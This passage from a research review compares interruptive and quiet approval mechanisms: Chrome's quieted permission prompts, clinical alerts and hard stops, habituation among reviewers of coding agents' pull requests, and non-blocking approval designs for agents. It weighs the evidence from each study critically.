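These rules didn't affect most unwanted prompts, so Google replaced the three-denials rule with a small machine-learning model that runs on the user's device. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The model's inputs include how the user has answered recent prompts, how many they have seen, and whether they clicked or typed on the page in the previous five seconds. They don't include which site is making the request. Chrome runs the model only if the user has seen at least four ordinary prompts in 28 days, and shows the quiet version if the model predicts that they are very unlikely to grant permission.

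Harbach and colleagues tested the model on more than 20 million desktop requests for notifications or the user's location. It made the decision for 43% of the notification requests and quieted 96% of those. They report 99% precision, meaning that people granted only about 1% of the notification requests it quieted, and 96% recall, meaning that it quieted 96% of the requests people didn't grant.

Both figures are less impressive than they look. A system that quieted 96% of requests at random would also have a recall of about 96%. The precision is high partly because the quiet prompt discourages people from granting requests, as Harbach and colleagues acknowledge. Google had set the model to be right at least 95% of the time when people saw the ordinary prompt. Suppose people would have granted exactly 5% of the quieted requests with the ordinary prompt, and the quiet prompt cut this by 79%,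 as in the desktop pilot. They would then grant about 1%, and the measured precision would be about 99%, even though the model had been wrong about 5% of the requests it quieted.

### What users said

In March 2023, Harbach and colleagues also surveyed desktop users shortly after Chrome quieted a request. They analysed 13,109 responses from 156 countries, and about half of the respondents answered each set of questions. About 84% found Chrome's intervention at least moderately helpful, and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. Among those who explained their unease, the most common answer was that they wanted more control.

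Before the survey appeared, 51% hadn't noticed the request. Harbach and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted a prompt that didn't interrupt, but people who never saw the request hadn't decided against it. In Harbach's separate survey about ordinary desktop prompts, 30% of people who had ignored one said they hadn't noticed it, while 51% gave a sensible reason, such as not needing the feature or wanting to decide later. Usage logs therefore can't show whether someone ignored a prompt on purpose or never noticed it.

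A quarter of respondents to the quiet-prompt survey said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request after all, far more than the 1% who granted one. Harbach and colleagues suggest that people often don't act on what they say about privacy. Another likely reason is that they couldn't find the button, since only 40% picked a useful first step for overriding the block. Of those who saw the standard quiet prompt, 32% were at least moderately likely to allow the request but didn't pick a useful step.

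These percentages may not hold for Chrome's users in general. Google sent out 2.9 million invitations, and fewer than one in 200 led to a usable response. People who find popups annoying were probably less likely to answer a popup survey, and they may also like quiet prompts the most.

### Prompts that expire and permissions that lapse

Chrome's newer models can also analyse a snapshot of the page and, if it is in English, its text, according to *Permissions Prediction Service*, documentation from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. This should help with requests that make sense on a particular site, which the first model could not recognise. If the prediction fails, Chrome shows the ordinary prompt, so a technical fault interrupts the user rather than causing them to miss a request.

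Android's ordinary prompt kept blocking the page for years after the experiment. In July 2026, Agarwal and Sartori announced in *Lighter notification prompts on Android* that from Chrome version 155 the prompt would leave the page usable and disappear after a while. If the user hasn't answered by then, Chrome tells the site that no decision has been made and grants no permission. Users therefore have a deadline but little reason to hurry, because they can still turn notifications on later with a few taps in a menu. Agarwal and Sartori report that people understood the new prompt about as well as the old one and found it much less disruptive, but they give no figures.

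Chrome now also revokes permissions that people have already granted. In October 2025, Google announced in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that it would do this for sites that send many notifications and that the user rarely visits. It also reported that people interact with fewer than 1% of notifications. Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026) report in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* that by August 2026, Chrome's various measures against abuse had cut notifications on Android by more than seven billion a day that year.

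Chrome can remove billions of notifications a day, and in its tests this barely reduced the number that people clicked. Many of the original grants were therefore probably mistakes or had outlived their purpose, although a notification can be useful without a click, like a message that a parcel has arrived. This makes the grant rate a doubtful measure of success. In the March 2020 experiment, allowing a scam site and allowing a calendar counted as equally good outcomes. There was no independent measure of which sites deserved permission, so the experiment can't show whether quiet prompts made people better at deciding which sites to allow.

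### When the predictable answer is yes

Letting people ignore notification prompts is fairly safe. Most people don't want notifications, so a model that always predicts "no" would usually be right. When it is wrong, the user misses some updates from a site that otherwise works normally.

Coding agents differ from Chrome on both counts. Claude Code's users approve well over 90% of permission prompts, so a model that quiets only the requests people are very unlikely to grant would quiet few of them. Sparing users the prompts they predictably approve would mean running those actions without asking, as Claude Code's auto mode does, and a mistake could delete files.

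An agent could instead show its requests quietly and treat no response as a refusal, but a developer who overlooked a request to install a missing library might return to find the job stuck at its second step. Refusing by default is safe only when little depends on the request, so it would also be unsuitable for hospital alerts about a treatment that a patient needs. Chrome's users can read the news without noticing the crossed-out bell, but a developer must eventually find the agent's request for the job to finish, so a quiet prompt for an agent would need to be much easier to find again than Chrome's was.

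## Hospital alerts that stop the clinician and alerts that do not

Hospital software often checks a clinician's orders against the patient's record and shows an alert when it finds a possible problem. A doctor who misses an alert may leave a patient without treatment, which is more serious than the few notifications a Chrome user loses by missing a quiet prompt. Researchers have run trials to test how forcefully these alerts should interrupt, and some tracked prescriptions and patients as well as clicks.

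Alerts come in three main designs. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) calls an alert passive if it appears on the screen but needs no response, and interruptive if the clinician has to respond. An interruptive alert is usually a pop-up that the clinician can dismiss with a click or a short reason. A hard stop blocks the order until the clinician does something more, such as phoning the pharmacy.

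The alerts also differ in what happens when the clinician does nothing. If a clinician ignores a passive warning about a dangerous drug, the order goes through, but if they ignore a hard stop, the patient doesn't get the drug. A coding agent's approval prompt is most like the pop-up, because it halts the work but the user can dismiss it with one keypress.

### Notes that few people act on

Lo and colleagues (2009) tested passive reminders in primary care. The reminders appeared when a doctor prescribed a drug that called for a baseline laboratory test the patient hadn't had. Doctors ordered the test in 41% of cases with the reminders and 39% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

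Steele, Eisert and colleagues (2005) had more success with alerts that appeared while a doctor was writing the prescription (*The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*). The doctor could then proceed, change the order, cancel it or order a test. Test ordering rose from 39% to 51%. However, the study compared one clinic before and after the change, so something else may have contributed.

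A more recent trial, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025), compared the two designs directly in neurology clinics that didn't routinely ask every patient about suicide. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up or a line in the patient summary that read "elevated suicide risk score". Hovering over the line opened the same pop-up, so both groups could get the same information.

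Clinicians chose to assess the patient's risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and 12 of 307 with the passive line (4%). The researchers found a written assessment for 63 of those 121 visits (52%) and 11 of those 12. Some clinicians may have agreed only to close the window, while others may have asked the questions without recording the answers. Written assessments were still more common with the pop-up, at 22% of all visits compared with 4% for the passive line.

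A year earlier, with no alert, the same clinics had recorded an assessment in 8% of comparable visits. The trial's 4% appears to leave out clinicians who assessed a patient without opening the alert, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the passive line made things worse.

The trial also can't show that the pop-up protected anyone, because the records contained no suicide attempts in either group over the next 30 days. The model's average risk estimate was between 3% and 4%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the gap suggests the model overestimated the risk in these clinics.

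### Hundreds of pop-ups for one prescription

A study of heart failure care gives a better idea of the drawbacks of interrupting clinicians. Many patients with heart failure would benefit from a type of drug called an ACE inhibitor but leave hospital without a prescription. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) compared two alerts recommending the drug, a pop-up that appeared when a clinician was entering orders and an item in the sidebar of the patient's record. The study covered 958 hospital stays, and clinicians saw one version for patients with odd record numbers and the other for patients with even ones.

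| | Pop-up | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians responded at least once | 40.6% | 13.1% |
| Clinicians recorded a reason not to prescribe | 33.1% | 11.3% |
| Clinicians ordered an ACE inhibitor within 12 hours of an alert | 17.6% | 10.3% |
| Patient left with an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug | 79.6% | 74.2% |

The difference in the last row is only just significant (p = 0.05) and much smaller than the difference in responses. Most of the extra responses were reasons not to prescribe. These can be useful because they show the next doctor that leaving out the drug was deliberate, but a product team that measured only responses would think the pop-up had tripled its success.

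Clinicians responded to 1.7% of the pop-ups, which appeared a median of 14 times per stay. If the 5.4-point difference is real, one more patient left with the drug for every 19 stays, or roughly every 260 pop-ups. The trial didn't measure what else those clinicians were doing or whether they became less attentive to other alerts, and both affect whether the pop-ups were worthwhile.

Some pop-ups are much more efficient. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* reports another before-and-after comparison, this time of a pop-up for sinus infections. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge it, and the share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%.

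An alert can also work without a pop-up if it appears at the right time. EHRIntelligence reports a trial in more than 60 cardiology clinics that tested two ways of recommending another underused heart-failure drug to clinicians, a banner-like alert in the patient's record and a monthly message. The banner increased prescribing more than the message, and led to one extra prescription for about every six patients compared with usual care. The monthly message resembles asynchronous review, but the patient isn't there when the clinician reads it, so acting on it takes a separate effort.

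Bell and colleagues' review of 69 studies contains little good evidence on passive alerts. Eight of the 12 randomised trials of interruptive alerts found that the alerts improved prescribing. All four studies that used only passive alerts also found an improvement, but none of them was randomised. Bell and colleagues warn of possible publication bias, which could explain why all four found an improvement.

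### A hard stop and four delayed treatments

Patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial their team ran at two Philadelphia hospitals to keep clinicians from prescribing the two drugs together.

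The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to two groups. For one group, the software blocked any order that would combine the drugs. Clinicians could cancel the drug the patient was already taking, phone the pharmacy, or state that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used this exception only seven times. For the control group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned to warn the clinician, as usual.

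The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 hard stops (57.2%) and after 20 of the 148 control-group orders (13.5%) that would have triggered one. The hard stop therefore cut the share of orders that clinicians repeated by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the hard stop were 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The hard stop worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, although the groups still differed at the end.

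The ethics board originally questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the hard stop. It later stopped the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received needed treatment on time. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as prevention. The other two got warfarin one and three days late. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

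The four patients were about 8% of the 52 whose orders triggered a hard stop (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 19%). The trial didn't measure how many cases of serious bleeding the hard stop prevented, so it can't show whether the benefits outweighed the delays. The main measure of success also couldn't detect the problem, because it counted giving up on an urgently needed antibiotic as a good response.

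An alert that clinicians could dismiss might have avoided the delays, but it might not have worked. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes another randomised trial of alerts about drugs that patients shouldn't take with warfarin. Clinicians could dismiss those alerts, which had no clear effect.

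Powers and colleagues reviewed the research on hard stops. According to TechTarget's summary, they concluded that hard stops have an important role but need careful testing with users, because poor design makes unintended consequences more likely. One study in their review suggested that clinicians accepted its hard stops because there were so few.

Alerts that don't block an order can also do harm, or change what doctors do without saving lives. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. With alerts, doctors consulted kidney specialists more often and fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse, but deaths did not fall. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* cites a 2021 trial in which patients at non-teaching hospitals died more often with kidney alerts than without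 them.

### What override rates hide

Clinicians override an alert when they go ahead despite it. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2% in 23 studies. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked overrides against guidelines and patients' records to judge whether they were appropriate:

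| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

(The review's summary gives 27% as the lowest figure for appropriate kidney overrides, but one of its tables includes a study with 12%.)

The ranges are wide partly because hospitals use different alerts. The review for the US agency cites research in which between 8% and 83% of alerts were clinically relevant. If only 8% of alerts are relevant, a perfect clinician would override the other 92%. An override rate is therefore as hard to interpret as an approval rate for coding agents.

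Clinicians can override most of the correct alerts even when most of their overrides are appropriate. In a study by Straichman and colleagues, included in the review by Poly's team, clinicians overrode 96.2% of alerts, and 84.5% of the overrides were appropriate. At those rates, clinicians would override 962 of 1,000 alerts, including about 149 that they should have heeded, and accept 38. Even if all 38 accepted alerts were correct, clinicians would have heeded only 38 of 187 correct alerts, or about 20%. All five studies in the review that looked at harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more of it.

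Some overrides are postponements. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that clinicians overrode a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease 742 times out of 1,243 (59.6%). In 650 of those overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible steps before changing a prescription, but a pop-up that requires an immediate answer records them as refusals. Clinicians chose "remind me next visit" another 182 times.

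Alerts with a narrower target can do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert about certain painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down those drugs. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts. The annual acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66%, without the decline that Strom's team saw within months. The alert appeared only about 600 times in its busiest year, which may have helped.

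Clinicians accepted 96% of these alerts when the patient had no record of taking such painkillers before, but only 40% when there was one. They were evidently not dismissing every alert by reflex. If a patient has taken a drug without trouble, the doctor has a reason to continue it, although it could still cause harm later.

### When blocking is worth the delay

The right design depends first on what happens if the clinician does nothing. The heart-failure alerts recommended a treatment, so a clinician who ignored one left the patient without it. A pop-up makes sense there if the treatment matters, because it gets more attention and doesn't hold up other drugs for long. The warfarin alert was meant to prevent a treatment, so ignoring a passive version would have exposed the patient to the drug interaction, while blocking the order could have kept a needed drug from the patient.

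For an alert that opposes an action, a simple calculation shows how much depends on its accuracy. Let q be the share of alerts that are right and g the extra share of dangerous orders that a hard stop prevents. L is the average harm when a dangerous order goes through, and D is the average harm from blocking an order that should have gone through. Leaving aside the clinician's time, a hard stop is worthwhile if

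q × g × L > (1 − q) × D.

In the warfarin trial, the hard stop raised the share of desired responses by 43.7 percentage points. Suppose a hard stop has the same effect on another alert, so g is again 0.437. If 83% of that alert's warnings are correct, a hard stop is worthwhile as long as a dangerous order does at least half as much harm as a wrongful block. If only 8% are correct, a dangerous order has to do about 26 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

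Urgency raises D. Blocking a routine prescription for an hour may do no harm, but the same delay could be dangerous for a patient with a severe infection. D also depends on how easily the clinician can get past a mistaken block. It stays low if a pharmacist answers at once, but if nobody picks up the phone, a brief check could become a missed dose. Without a quick way past it, a hard stop is a poor choice for urgent treatment unless its warnings are almost always right.

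Improving the alerts can reduce both drawbacks. The agency's review describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that used more information from each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and better identified real problems. For a coding agent, this would mean checking whether a folder has a backup before asking about every deletion in it.

Clinicians may need to postpone a decision that isn't urgent without losing track of it. *Electronic Strategies for Tailored Exercise to Prevent Falls* describes a pop-up that appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record, sometimes before the patient arrived. Clinicians often cancelled or deferred it, probably because they couldn't yet discuss exercise with the patient. The researchers want an early alert that lets clinicians act later in the visit, such as when they enter orders.

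A coding agent's request to delete old files could likewise wait, because keeping them a little longer does no harm. But when the agent asks to restart a failed payment server, every minute without an answer costs sales, so the agent should interrupt the developer and, if nobody responds, alert someone else.

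## Pull requests from coding agents: review without a deadline

Software teams already review much of their agents' work when it is convenient. When an agent finishes a task, it often opens a pull request, which keeps its changes separate from the main code until someone merges them. Reviewers can comment on particular lines, and they can approve the request, ask for changes or leave only comments. The author then revises the code if needed, and the reviewers look again.

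Pull requests are probably the most common way to review agents' work asynchronously. The reviewer has no time limit, the agent can start another task, and an unanswered request normally stays open. But reviewers judge finished changes instead of approving each command before it runs. If the agent deleted the wrong .tmp files on a developer's computer while preparing its changes, rejecting the pull request won't restore them.

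### More approvals and fewer comments

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. These people wrote 11,429 reviews on public projects over about seven months, ending in July 2025. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

| Outcome of the review | First tenth | Last tenth |
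|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented only (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |

Comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Comparing the first half of each reviewer's reviews with the second half shows a smaller change, with approval rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% less so.

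The median time to review also rose between the two halves, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The rise may not reflect greater care, because the clock starts when the pull request opens. Someone who approves a request in ten seconds may still add twelve hours to the record if it was opened the night before. Yu and colleagues did not measure reading time separately from waiting time. Meta (2022) does this for its own engineers. It tracks "Eyeball Time", the time reviewers spend looking at a change, because it worried that pressure for faster reviews would encourage rubber-stamping.

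### Dates, size and human code

Approval could have risen for reasons unrelated to experience, such as a general trend over those months. To check this, Yu and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the person's experience with agent code. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for 46%. This is only weak evidence for the effect of experience, because a person's experience and the date increase together, and half of the 400 reviewers had 17 or fewer reviews with which to separate the two.

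The changes didn't get smaller either, since the median number of lines stayed about the same. But size is a rough guide to difficulty, because twenty lines of documentation are easier to approve than twenty lines that check passwords.

In January 2025, approvals made up 30.7% of reviews of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of reviews of human ones in the same projects. By June, the approval rate had risen for agents' pull requests and fallen for human ones, leaving the agents' rate about ten percentage points higher. Reviewers therefore weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

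Still, the kind of work that people and agents did may have changed. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of human-only pull requests fell starting in June 2025 in projects that used agents. If agents were taking over the simple fixes, the remaining human requests would be harder to approve, and the same gap could appear without any change in how people reviewed.

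### Trust, backlog or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. One is that reviewers were justified in trusting the agents more. The agents received updates during 2025, and teams may have learned which tasks to give them. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by about nine or ten points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin. Improvements in all three products could explain that, but not an improvement in just one.

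Another explanation is that people with too many requests may let them wait and then approve them quickly. The longer waits fit this explanation, but the correlation between waiting time and approval was only 0.08, which could easily be chance.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation for rising approval rates. Their main evidence is that the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). But some of that correlation comes from how reviews are classified. An approval needs no comments, while a review that neither approves nor asks for changes consists of them, so people who approve more will tend to comment less whatever their reason. Better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less.

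Comments on agents' pull requests may be instructions rather than criticism. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that people often use them to steer the agent. Fewer comments could mean that the original task was clearer, so reviewers gave fewer instructions.

People don't seem to start out careless about AI-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled parts for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but didn't scan them in finer detail. The study covered a single session, so it can't show what happens after months of reviewing, and it didn't score how many defects people found.

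The approval rate would rise if fewer of the requests were bad, as justified trust implies, or if reviewers caught a smaller share of the bad ones, as habituation and backlog both imply. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know which changes were defective, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality.

### Changes that nobody visibly reviewed

Approval rates also leave out changes that people merge without any review. Gao and colleagues separated pull requests that people wrote with AI from those that agents opened under their own accounts:

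| Merged pull requests | Average comments | Average days to merge | No outside comment or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 2.8 | 3.1 | 19.8% |
| Human with AI | 0.3 | 0.4 | 79.0% |
| Agent alone | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7% |

The co-authored changes went through much faster and with far fewer comments. Gao and colleagues didn't compare similar tasks, so this may be partly because some of the changes were simple. A lack of comments also doesn't prove that nobody read a change, because a maintainer can read and merge it without commenting.

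Pull requests that agents opened alone drew more comments than those opened by humans. This may help explain why *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied merged faster, but those from four of them drew more comments. Results also depend heavily on which agents a study includes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found review records for 51% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5% of Codex's.

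The gap is much smaller at organisations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no traces of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of it.

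### Twice the output, with less written review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there. By April 2026, output per active developer had doubled and the company's total had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

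The shares below come from He and colleagues. The last two columns convert them into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the increase:

| | Share before | Share after | Count out of 100 before | Count out of 310 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
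| Automated review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more pull requests, though on a smaller share of the total. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the 65 commented reviews work out to about the same number per reviewer as before. In He and colleagues' monthly counts, the median reviewer likewise kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

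This looks more like backlog than habituation, because reviewers who had stopped paying attention should have written fewer comments in total. The reviewers Yu and colleagues followed may also have had a backlog, since a person with a fixed amount of time for careful reviews will write fewer comments per review as requests increase.

Careful review also stayed slow. Before the rise in volume, 90% of the pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. The time needed to finish 90% of them peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

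*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change at Meta roughly doubled in length in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of reviews waiting. Meta now lets software approve and merge some low-risk changes. Those changes cause far fewer incidents than the rest, but Meta selected them because they seemed safe, so the comparison can't show that the software reviews better than people.

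Reviewers can feel hurried even when nobody sets a deadline. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large company, though not everyone answered every question. About 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted at least that often. More people thought both problems had grown than shrunk since AI-assisted coding arrived. Reasons developers gave in interviews included the volume of requests, targets for merged code and waiting colleagues. One said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

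A pull request may therefore block a colleague without blocking the agent or the reviewer. Taking away the timer doesn't remove that pressure.

### What happened after the code was merged

At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a team reverses a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the work instead of patching it. Automated reviewers may also have caught defects that people no longer looked for. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects and gives little information about how hard the code will be to maintain.

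Studies of public projects give mixed results. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a problem introduced by an earlier one. A language model checked each suspected fix, and the researchers compared samples of its answers with human judgments. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

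Kraishan counted reversals over 90 days instead. The rate was 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, and the rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. Codex did best on this measure, although it had the highest rate of verified fixes among the five agents in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data.

One reason may be that Kraishan looked for any commit that seemed to reverse something in the file the pull request had changed most, so the search could include reversals of someone else's work. Most of the agents' pull requests also came from projects that supplied no human pull requests for comparison, so differences between projects could affect the result.

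Neither study compares code people approved early in their experience with code they approved later, so the extra fixes can't show that the rise in approval let more defects through. The agents in both studies also date from before August 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents.

### Reading faster and finding less

Older research on code inspection helps to show what a thinner review might cost. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises measurements that Russell published in 1991. Multiplying his detection rates by the reading speeds gives the last column:

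| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Reviewers who read faster found far fewer errors in the same amount of code, but about as many per hour. If this holds for agents' code, a reviewer who gets twice as much code and no extra time will find about as many defects as before and miss nearly all the additional ones, possibly without noticing any decline.

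The relationship between reading speed and defects found might not be causal, because inspectors may slow down when they meet bad code. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) includes a comparison in which developers who checked their own code at more than 700 lines an hour found 14% of its defects, while colleagues who read at a little over 200 found 68%. The colleagues hadn't written the code, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

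Experiments give firmer evidence that hurrying matters. In one described in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), software testers under time pressure each found fewer defects, but more per unit of effort. Several hurried testers together could find 71% more defects for the same total effort, although someone would have to sort out the duplicates. A team with more reviewers than time might therefore do better with two quick, independent reviews than with one slow one, though the second review wouldn't help much if both reviewers had the same habit of approving.

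### Why these approval rates don't compare with those for commands

The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study had no formal deadline, but their comments still became sparser as their approvals rose. Removing a deadline is evidently not enough to prevent visible scrutiny from declining. But nobody reviewed the same changes through a prompt that stopped the agent, so these data can't show whether asynchronous review is better or worse at sustaining scrutiny.

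Comparing the 42.4% approval rate with the 97% of commands that Claude Code's users approve doesn't help either, because a reviewer who only comments on a pull request hasn't refused it. Among reviews that either approved or asked for changes, the approval rate rose from 71% to 88%. The 42.4% rate is also a share of reviews, not of pull requests, so a change approved after two rounds of comments counts as one approval in three reviews. Rejections of Claude Code's plans are hard to interpret for much the same reason.

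A pull request also bundles many decisions into one. Suppose each of an agent's edits independently has a 1% chance of needing correction. A reviewer who judges the edits one at a time and makes no mistakes will approve 99% of them. If the agent puts 50 such edits into each pull request, there is about a 39% chance that at least one needs correction, so the same reviewer will approve only about 61% of pull requests on first review.

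## Agents that keep working while a request waits

An agent can keep working after it opens a pull request because it has already finished its changes. It is harder to keep working while a single action awaits permission, since the agent may need the result for its next step. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent security found that runtime approval was the only kind of protection that pauses the agent so that a person can decide. Some newer designs pause only the action and let the agent continue with other work.

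### One request from start to finish

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes software tools that can hold an action for approval while the agent works on something else. Pan and Hou built them into a commercial work-order system used by companies with many shops, where 20 of the 85 tools require approval.

Suppose a chain's agent needs to replace the published opening hours of 40 shops for a public holiday. The software starts with the tool's own risk level, say medium, and adjusts it for the circumstances. This action gains a level for affecting more than ten items, another for overwriting published content and another for running as a batch, which takes it to critical, the top of the scale. Anything rated high or critical needs approval. Changing one shop's hours would gain a level for overwriting published content but lose one for affecting a single item, so it would stay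 at medium and run immediately.

For the 40 shops, the software saves a snapshot of the request, including the tool's name, its inputs, the shops it has identified and the risk assessment. It then notifies the approver and gives the agent an ID for the pending request and an estimated wait. Meanwhile, the agent can draft the staff rota or tell the user that the new hours need approval. If the manager approves, the software restores the snapshot, runs the action and notifies the agent. If the manager refuses, the agent receives the reason and can plan around it.

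With the snapshot, the language model doesn't have to write the request again an hour later, when it might leave out a shop or get a date wrong. But the snapshot has to survive until the answer arrives. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports tests of this on Deep Agents, a toolkit for building agents. After a restart with the same saved state, the pending action was still there and the answer applied to it, but with an empty store, the pending work was gone.

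Resuming can also repeat work. In one of those tests, the researchers grouped a finished edit with one that was awaiting approval. After the approval, the finished edit ran again, and the duplicate stopped the program from compiling. Pan and Hou guard against this by assigning a key to each action that changes data. If the same key appears again within 24 hours, the software returns the first result instead of repeating the action.

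Pan and Hou also compared their tools with an ordinary interface on 50 tasks. Agents completed 88% of the tasks with the new tools and 64% with the ordinary interface. The new tools also had better search and error messages, so the comparison can't show how much non-blocking approval contributed. It also didn't measure whether approvers made good decisions.

### Notifying the person while the agent stays paused

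A request sent to someone's phone can look non-blocking even though the agent has stopped. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal-agent framework that sends approve and deny buttons to the user's Telegram chat or to a web page and keeps the agent paused until the user answers. The agent in *AgentClick* (2026) also waits after it sends an email draft, a plan or some code to a browser page, where the user can edit it before approving.

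Both systems partly solve the problem by letting the user leave the terminal. SemaClaw can also hold requests from several agents at once and match each answer to its request, so if one of five agents is waiting, the other four can keep working. But a job with only one agent stops until the user replies, and a Telegram message can interrupt a conversation just as a dialog box interrupts typing.

### Approvals that arrive too late

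The longer a request waits, the more the situation can change. Suppose the agent asks at 10 a.m. to change the shops' opening hours. At noon, a pipe bursts in one shop and its manager marks it as closed. Head office approves the request at 3 p.m., and the saved action overwrites the closure. The snapshot ensures that the action is the one head office saw, but it doesn't prevent conditions at the shops from changing before approval.

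Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this problem in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of actions that were acceptable when approved were no longer acceptable eight simulation steps later. These results show that a correct approval can become wrong without anyone making a mistake or attacking the system. The approver was software and the delays were short, so the figures don't predict how often a person's approval will become outdated.

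Shraga and colleagues then added a check that estimates how long each approval will last:

steps until expiry ≈ distance from the limit / recent change per step

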